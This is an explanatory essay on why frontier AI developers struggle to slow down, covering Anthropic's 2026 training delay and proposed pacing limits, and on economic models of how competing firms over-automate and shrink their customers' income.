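In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and called on developers to slow down. But in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China's.

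### When survival outweighs current revenue

A developer has more reason to give up revenue or profit now in order to stay in the race under these conditions:

- **Customers can switch easily.** Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used on OpenRouter reportedly rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The figure reached @IT third-hand, and OpenRouter makes switching easier than most ways of buying AI.
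- **Rivals imitate quickly.** Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, buy the same training material later at lower prices and adopt methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.
- **Fixed costs are high.** In Hotelling's model, a firm keeps some customers as long as its cost disadvantage is below 3t, but those customers may not bring in enough to pay for training and rented chips.
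- **Investors pay for market position.** RedMonk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep growing to justify their valuations. If losing the lead also makes it harder to raise money, one weak model can leave a developer unable to afford the next.

These conditions reinforce one another. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that when a company holds back, its rivals can win over researchers, customers and investors, which makes catching up even harder.

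Loyal customers reduce the pressure. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% open ones. Companies that run open models themselves must manage the hardware, security and legal compliance, which gives customers of a closed developer a reason to stay even when its lead is small. But Mozilla's chief technology officer said that companies choose closed models only for particular kinds of work, so a developer could keep a customer and still lose most of that customer's token usage.

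Scarce computing capacity protects a developer that has fallen behind, because the leader can't serve all of that developer's customers. If the leader had room for only a fifth of them, the developer in the earlier example would make $2.4 billion over six months without building the $4 billion model, compared with $2 billion if it built the model for a two-month lead. New data centres would remove this protection.

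Patient funding lets a developer fall behind in one round of competition without going out of business. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and @IT reports that a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several open-weight developers. But this money may put more pressure on other developers, since a rival that can lose money for years is unlikely to drop out.

Binding rules could make all developers slow down together. In the contest model, a rule that halved everyone's spending would leave each developer's chance of winning unchanged and increase its profit. Developers would not have to trust each other to cut spending, as long as the rule covered all of them and someone could enforce it.

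### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones.

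Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment with human intentions. No security or safety incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work.

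Six weeks is a large part of a lead that may last only two or three months. In the earlier example, if rivals didn't slow down, losing six weeks of a three-month lead would cut the lead's value from $4.5 billion to $2.25 billion, and the model would no longer earn back its cost.

Amodei thinks restraint can also help a company commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better for the leading company. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pushes others to build more powerful AI sooner.

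The delay probably won't slow AI development much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. They think the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

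Critics also doubt how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knows when it had planned to start pretraining, and that it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October 26 prospectus. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so customers still got a new model on time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training.

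The delay described in the prospectus was probably real, because Anthropic could face legal trouble for misleading investors. But the prospectus doesn't show how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company was short of chips, so it could use some of the computing it had set aside for pretraining to serve customers or do other research.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

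Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait. It had the highest-scoring public model on Raschka's index and had just raised $81 billion from its stock market listing. The delay is therefore evidence that a well-funded leader can hold back a little, but a developer in third place with less money might not be able to.

Anthropic seems to have given up more earlier in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, which directly cost it some revenue.

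OpenAI has held back too, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

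Google launched four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Why no developer stops alone

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why Anthropic might want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a bad outcome more likely. But every developer can believe this about itself, and then none of them stops.

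Pausing may also put a developer further behind in the future than it does now. If a developer pauses for a month today, its rivals get about a month ahead. 80,000 Hours argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, a rival could make several months' progress in that time and keep pulling away.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Their letter, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei has since proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

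OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of limit in November 2026, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss figures in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so a developer could reach the limit and still make its models more capable.

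Developers could also cheat on a limit to how well their models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary text poorly and so stay within the limit.

Governments had not agreed to any binding limit. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, also objected to Amodei's proposals, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest developers would let those developers keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reported.

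American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but those developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it. A limit on computing or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Qian doubts that such estimates will settle the matter, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

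## Automation that shrinks the customers' income

A company that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but those workers were also some company's customers. If many companies do the same, they may all lose sales. This is a greater threat to the revenue of businesses that use AI than to the revenue of the developers that sell it to them.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model how each firm's layoffs take spending away from its whole industry, with most of the loss falling on other firms. Economists call this a demand externality.

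### Seven firms that share their customers

Each of N firms starts with human workers and decides what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. A task costs w with a worker and c with AI, so automating it saves s = w − c. The firm also pays to integrate AI into its work. This cost rises faster as the firm automates more, because it automates the easiest tasks first, and k sets how steep the rise is.

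Workers spend a fraction λ of their pay on the industry's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of that pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending from the industry:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms still produce as much as before, so the price falls until buyers take it all. Each firm receives 1/N of the industry's revenue. It saves s by automating a task but bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, and it stops when the integration cost of one more task equals the difference:

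share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms maximized their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

share that is best for all the firms = (s − ℓ)/k

The paper's example, scaled here to millions of dollars, has seven firms, each with a wage bill of $1 million. AI could do all of a firm's work for $300,000, plus $500,000 to integrate it (k is 1). Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of any pay they lose, and other buyers spend $10 million. For every dollar of wages a firm replaces, it saves 70 cents before integration costs and the industry loses 35 cents of spending, but only 5 cents of that loss falls on the firm. The amounts below are in millions of dollars per firm.

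| Situation | Tasks automated | Revenue | Profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm automates | 0% | 1.93 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| All do what is best for the group | 35% | 1.81 | 0.990 | 0.755 |
| Each does what is best for itself | 65% | 1.70 | 0.945 | 0.545 |

Automating 65% of tasks is a dominant strategy, as cutting costs was for the four Cournot firms. If six firms stopped at 35% and one automated 65%, that firm would make $45,000 more and the other six would lose a total of $90,000. A firm that refused to automate while the others automated 65% would make only $0.734 million.

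The firms end up with 12% less revenue than before AI but slightly more profit, so they are worse off only compared with joint restraint. It follows from the equations that their profit falls below its starting level when s is less than (2 − 1/N)ℓ, which is 65 cents in this example. If AI cost 40 cents per dollar of wages instead of 30, they would all have been better off without it.

### When integration costs nothing

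Without integration costs, each firm automates either everything or nothing. Now suppose AI costs 60 cents per dollar of wages it replaces, saving the firm 40 cents. Workers spend 80% of their income on the product and recover only 20% of lost pay, so the industry loses 64 cents of spending for each dollar of wages cut. Everything else about the firms stays the same.

| Situation | One firm's profit ($ million) |
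|---|---|
| No firm automates | 1.23 |
| It alone automates | 1.54 |
| It alone holds back | 0.68 |
| All seven automate | 0.99 |

Automating adds $0.31 million to a firm's profit whatever the other six firms do. But when all seven automate, each makes $0.24 million less profit than if none had, and its revenue falls by 29%.

This outcome requires s to be smaller than ℓ, which becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper. Replaced workers can't cut their spending by more than the wages they lost, while the saving from replacing them approaches the whole wage as the cost of AI approaches zero. In this example, once AI costs less than 36 cents, the firms make more profit if they all automate than if they all hold back. The dilemma is worst for firms when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. Price cuts like those of 2026 therefore help the firms that use AI escape the dilemma,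 but they don't help the workers.

### What the AI developers earn

Developers benefit when their customers automate too much. If the whole cost of AI in the seven-firm example goes to developers, they collect $195,000 from each firm, compared with $105,000 under joint restraint.

But if a price war among the developers halved the cost of AI to 15 cents per dollar of wages, the firms would automate 80% of tasks instead of 65%. Developers would collect $120,000 from each firm, a fall of 38%. Each firm's revenue would also fall, from $1.70 million to $1.65 million, although its profit would rise to $1.01 million. Both declines depend on the assumed integration cost, and the example leaves out any new uses of AI that lower prices might make worthwhile.

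### More firms and better AI

Competition makes the externality worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost spending that its automation causes. With the same costs, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two firms 52.5%, seven firms 65% and a very large number of firms 70%. Unlike in Gans's model of demand prediction, the pressure on a firm doesn't weaken as its rivals adopt AI.

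Letting new firms enter doesn't fix the problem, and the threat of automation can even discourage them from entering. When integration is free and s is smaller than ℓ, no firm automates until the number of firms passes ℓ/s. Suppose that threshold is 2.3. Two firms would not automate, but a third firm's entry would make full automation worthwhile for all three and cut everyone's profit. A potential entrant that foresaw this might stay out, which would protect the two existing firms from competition.

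More productive AI also widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group. If AI produces 20% more per task than a worker, a firm can win sales from its rivals by automating more than they do. All seven firms try this, so each still gets a seventh of the revenue. They automate 89% of tasks, and each firm's profit falls to $0.85 million, less than it would have been without AI. The best rate for the group stays at 35%, because total revenue depends on what customers have to spend, not on how much the firms produce.

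Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this doesn't mean better AI makes people poorer overall. In this example, output is 18% higher and the price is much lower, so each dollar buys more.

### Agreements, basic income and taxes

Suppose four of the seven firms agree to maximize their combined profit. They count only four-sevenths of the lost spending, so they automate 50% of tasks, while the other three stay at 65%. The members gain about $11,000 each and the outsiders $30,000 each. A member would earn more by leaving. Even an agreement among all seven would be as hard to enforce as an agreement not to use a cheaper production method. A firm that has already replaced its staff can't quickly undo the change, so the threat of retaliation may not stop it.

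A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment whether or not they have lost a job. It raises spending and every firm's revenue, but a firm gets its share of the extra spending however much it automates, so its most profitable level of automation is still 65%. Higher profits may attract more firms, which leads to more automation. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the choice that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes profit after tax.

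Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation a little, since they spend some of it on the product. But the seven firms would still automate 61% of tasks even if they gave their workers all the profit.

The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In this example, the tax is 30 cents per dollar of wages replaced, which reduces automation to 35%. Each firm pays $105,000 and keeps $885,000, less than it would make without the tax. It reaches $990,000 only if the government returns the money to firms as a fixed payment. If workers received the fixed payments instead and spent half of the money on the product, each firm would make about $937,000. Firms would then have reason to oppose the tax, even though it is meant to protect them from the losses they cause each other.

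Measuring automation would be difficult. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy. Tax Research UK (2026) summarized their paper sympathetically, but a reader doubted that anyone could calculate how many people a company had not employed. A country that was alone in taxing automation might also push it abroad.

If AI became so cheap and easy to integrate that replacing every worker maximized the firms' combined profit, an automation tax would have nothing to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then tax profits to fund a basic income.

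### Different products and many industries

The seven firms sell the same product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, without a formal proof, that differentiated products would change the size of the problem but not remove it. A firm with 40% of the market would bear about 40% of the spending lost through its layoffs and ignore the rest. That seems right if the laid-off workers had bought from each firm in proportion to its market share. A firm whose own staff were unusually good customers would have more reason to keep them.

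The model's assumption of a single industry matters more. A monopolist in the model bears all of the lost spending, but a software monopolist in an economy with many industries would bear little of it, because programmers who lose their jobs also cut back on restaurants and cars. Dominant firms would therefore have almost as little reason as small ones to limit automation.

### Where the lost wages go

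Owners in the basic model spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spent a fifth of their profits on it, the seven firms would automate 64% of tasks instead of 65%. Total spending would fall less, but each firm would still share most of the effect with its rivals. The model also leaves out what AI developers and data-centre builders do with the money they receive, some of which becomes other people's wages.

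Re-employment has a much larger effect. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their pay instead of 30%, the gap between how much the firms automate and how much would be best for them would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 9. If workers recovered all of their pay, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Past evidence supports the more pessimistic assumptions, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

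Lower prices make up for part of the lost income. In the seven-firm example, the price falls by 12%, so workers who keep their jobs can buy 13% more of the product. But workers' total income falls by 45.5%, so as a group they can buy 38% less. Other buyers take what workers can no longer afford, so no goods go unsold. The firms lose revenue, but the economy's output doesn't fall. The paper measures the damage in money and leaves out what those other buyers gain.

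Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold shares in AI companies, forecast that AI will eliminate about 20 million American jobs in the long run but add $2 trillion to output and lower prices by 7% to 8%. They think the gains will outweigh the losses if competition passes the gains on to consumers and displaced workers find new jobs. The second condition assumes away much of the problem in the Layoff Trap model.

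### What a central bank could do

When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, a central bank can lower interest rates until other people borrow and spend the difference. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede in a later version of their paper that this would remove the case for an automation tax in an economy without frictions. They say demand is lost only if rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against future earnings. This is a large qualification to the March abstract, where they claimed that only an automation tax could fix the problem.

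*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes interest rates in a model of the whole economy. In its numerical example, automation raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital from 40% to 43%. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%. If it leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output ends up 7% lower, because workers spend less and firms then invest less.

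Keeping everyone employed may cause inflation at first. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so wages have to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut the dollar amount they pay, so prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed to keep everyone employed below zero. Fornaro and Wolf, who don't predict a slump, suggest subsidizing employment, which both lowers firms' costs and supports workers' incomes.

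Other researchers expect less from interest rate cuts. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) calls them necessary but insufficient, because they neither restore workers' share of income nor create new tasks for them. Verschuere and Cameron also think rate cuts can't close a gap caused by lost wages, and would rely on existing government programmes to support displaced workers. Fornaro and Wolf's example suggests that lower rates can close it, at least until they reach zero.

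### Firms that would keep their workers if others did

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) question whether automating is always a dominant strategy. In their model, a firm that combines AI with a human team earns more from each extra customer than a fully automated firm, because people can check the work and adapt it to the customer. But the firm with a human team has to pay that team even when business is slow.

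Suppose each firm has a payroll of $1 million and could save $600,000 of it by automating. Workers spend half their wages locally, and other buyers spend $2 million per firm. A firm that keeps its workers earns an extra 25 cents per dollar of local spending.

| What the other firms do | Local spending per firm | Extra earnings from keeping the team | Saving from automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $2.5 million | $625,000 | $600,000 |
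| Automate | $2.2 million | $550,000 | $600,000 |

A firm does better to keep its team if the other firms keep theirs, and to automate if they automate. Both outcomes can last, and firms may automate simply because they expect others to. Falling wages make it cheaper to keep a team but also reduce local spending, so this happens in fewer cases but is not ruled out.

Banerjee and Wang treat the Layoff Trap as the case in which workers' spending is too weak to change a firm's decision. In the example above, a temporary subsidy could move firms to the better outcome, and they would then have no reason to leave it. But in the Layoff Trap, they would start automating again as soon as the subsidy ended. Which description fits better probably depends on how much customers in an industry value human involvement.

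David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was blunter. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" based on a logical error that economists had exposed long ago. George's firm invests in AI companies, and his essay criticized job-loss forecasts in general, not the model in The Layoff Trap. That model requires only that displaced workers lose income for a time, not that work disappear forever.

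### Has demand fallen?

American spending had not fallen by late 2026. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter and the whole economy at 4.3%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that consumer spending then stalled in October, but one weak month after a strong quarter isn't much evidence of a lasting change. In *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, Chinn (2026) wrote in late November that demand still seemed to have momentum, although forecasts pointed to slower growth.

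US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reported that strong demand was limiting job cuts but that young people could hardly find work. Companies can replace workers with AI by not hiring, which layoff figures don't include. Verschuere and Cameron estimate that the industries most exposed to AI have 2.9 million fewer jobs than if their earlier trend had continued, mostly because of reduced hiring. Other changes since the pandemic could explain some of that shortfall.

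Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of them, about 21%, and for 28% of November's cuts, as *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reported. These are announcements, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Even if AI caused all 142,393, they are less than 1% of the 20 million jobs in Verschuere and Cameron's forecast, too few to show up in national spending.

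Some of the model's conditions were present. Richer households drove most of the growth in consumer spending. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%. Cheaper AI was therefore not yet raising workers' real pay. But the Federal Reserve's interest rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and markets expected it to rise in December. The central bank was trying to restrain demand and could cut rates substantially if demand weakened.

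Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more specific test, which is whether profits fall while companies lay off large numbers of workers. That had not happened nationally, as US corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). Spending on AI equipment and data centres supported both profits and jobs, and could be hiding a loss of demand elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are automating the same work. Falling profits there would still be hard to interpret, because cheap AI also lets rivals undercut each other's prices, which could reduce profits even if no customer had lost income.
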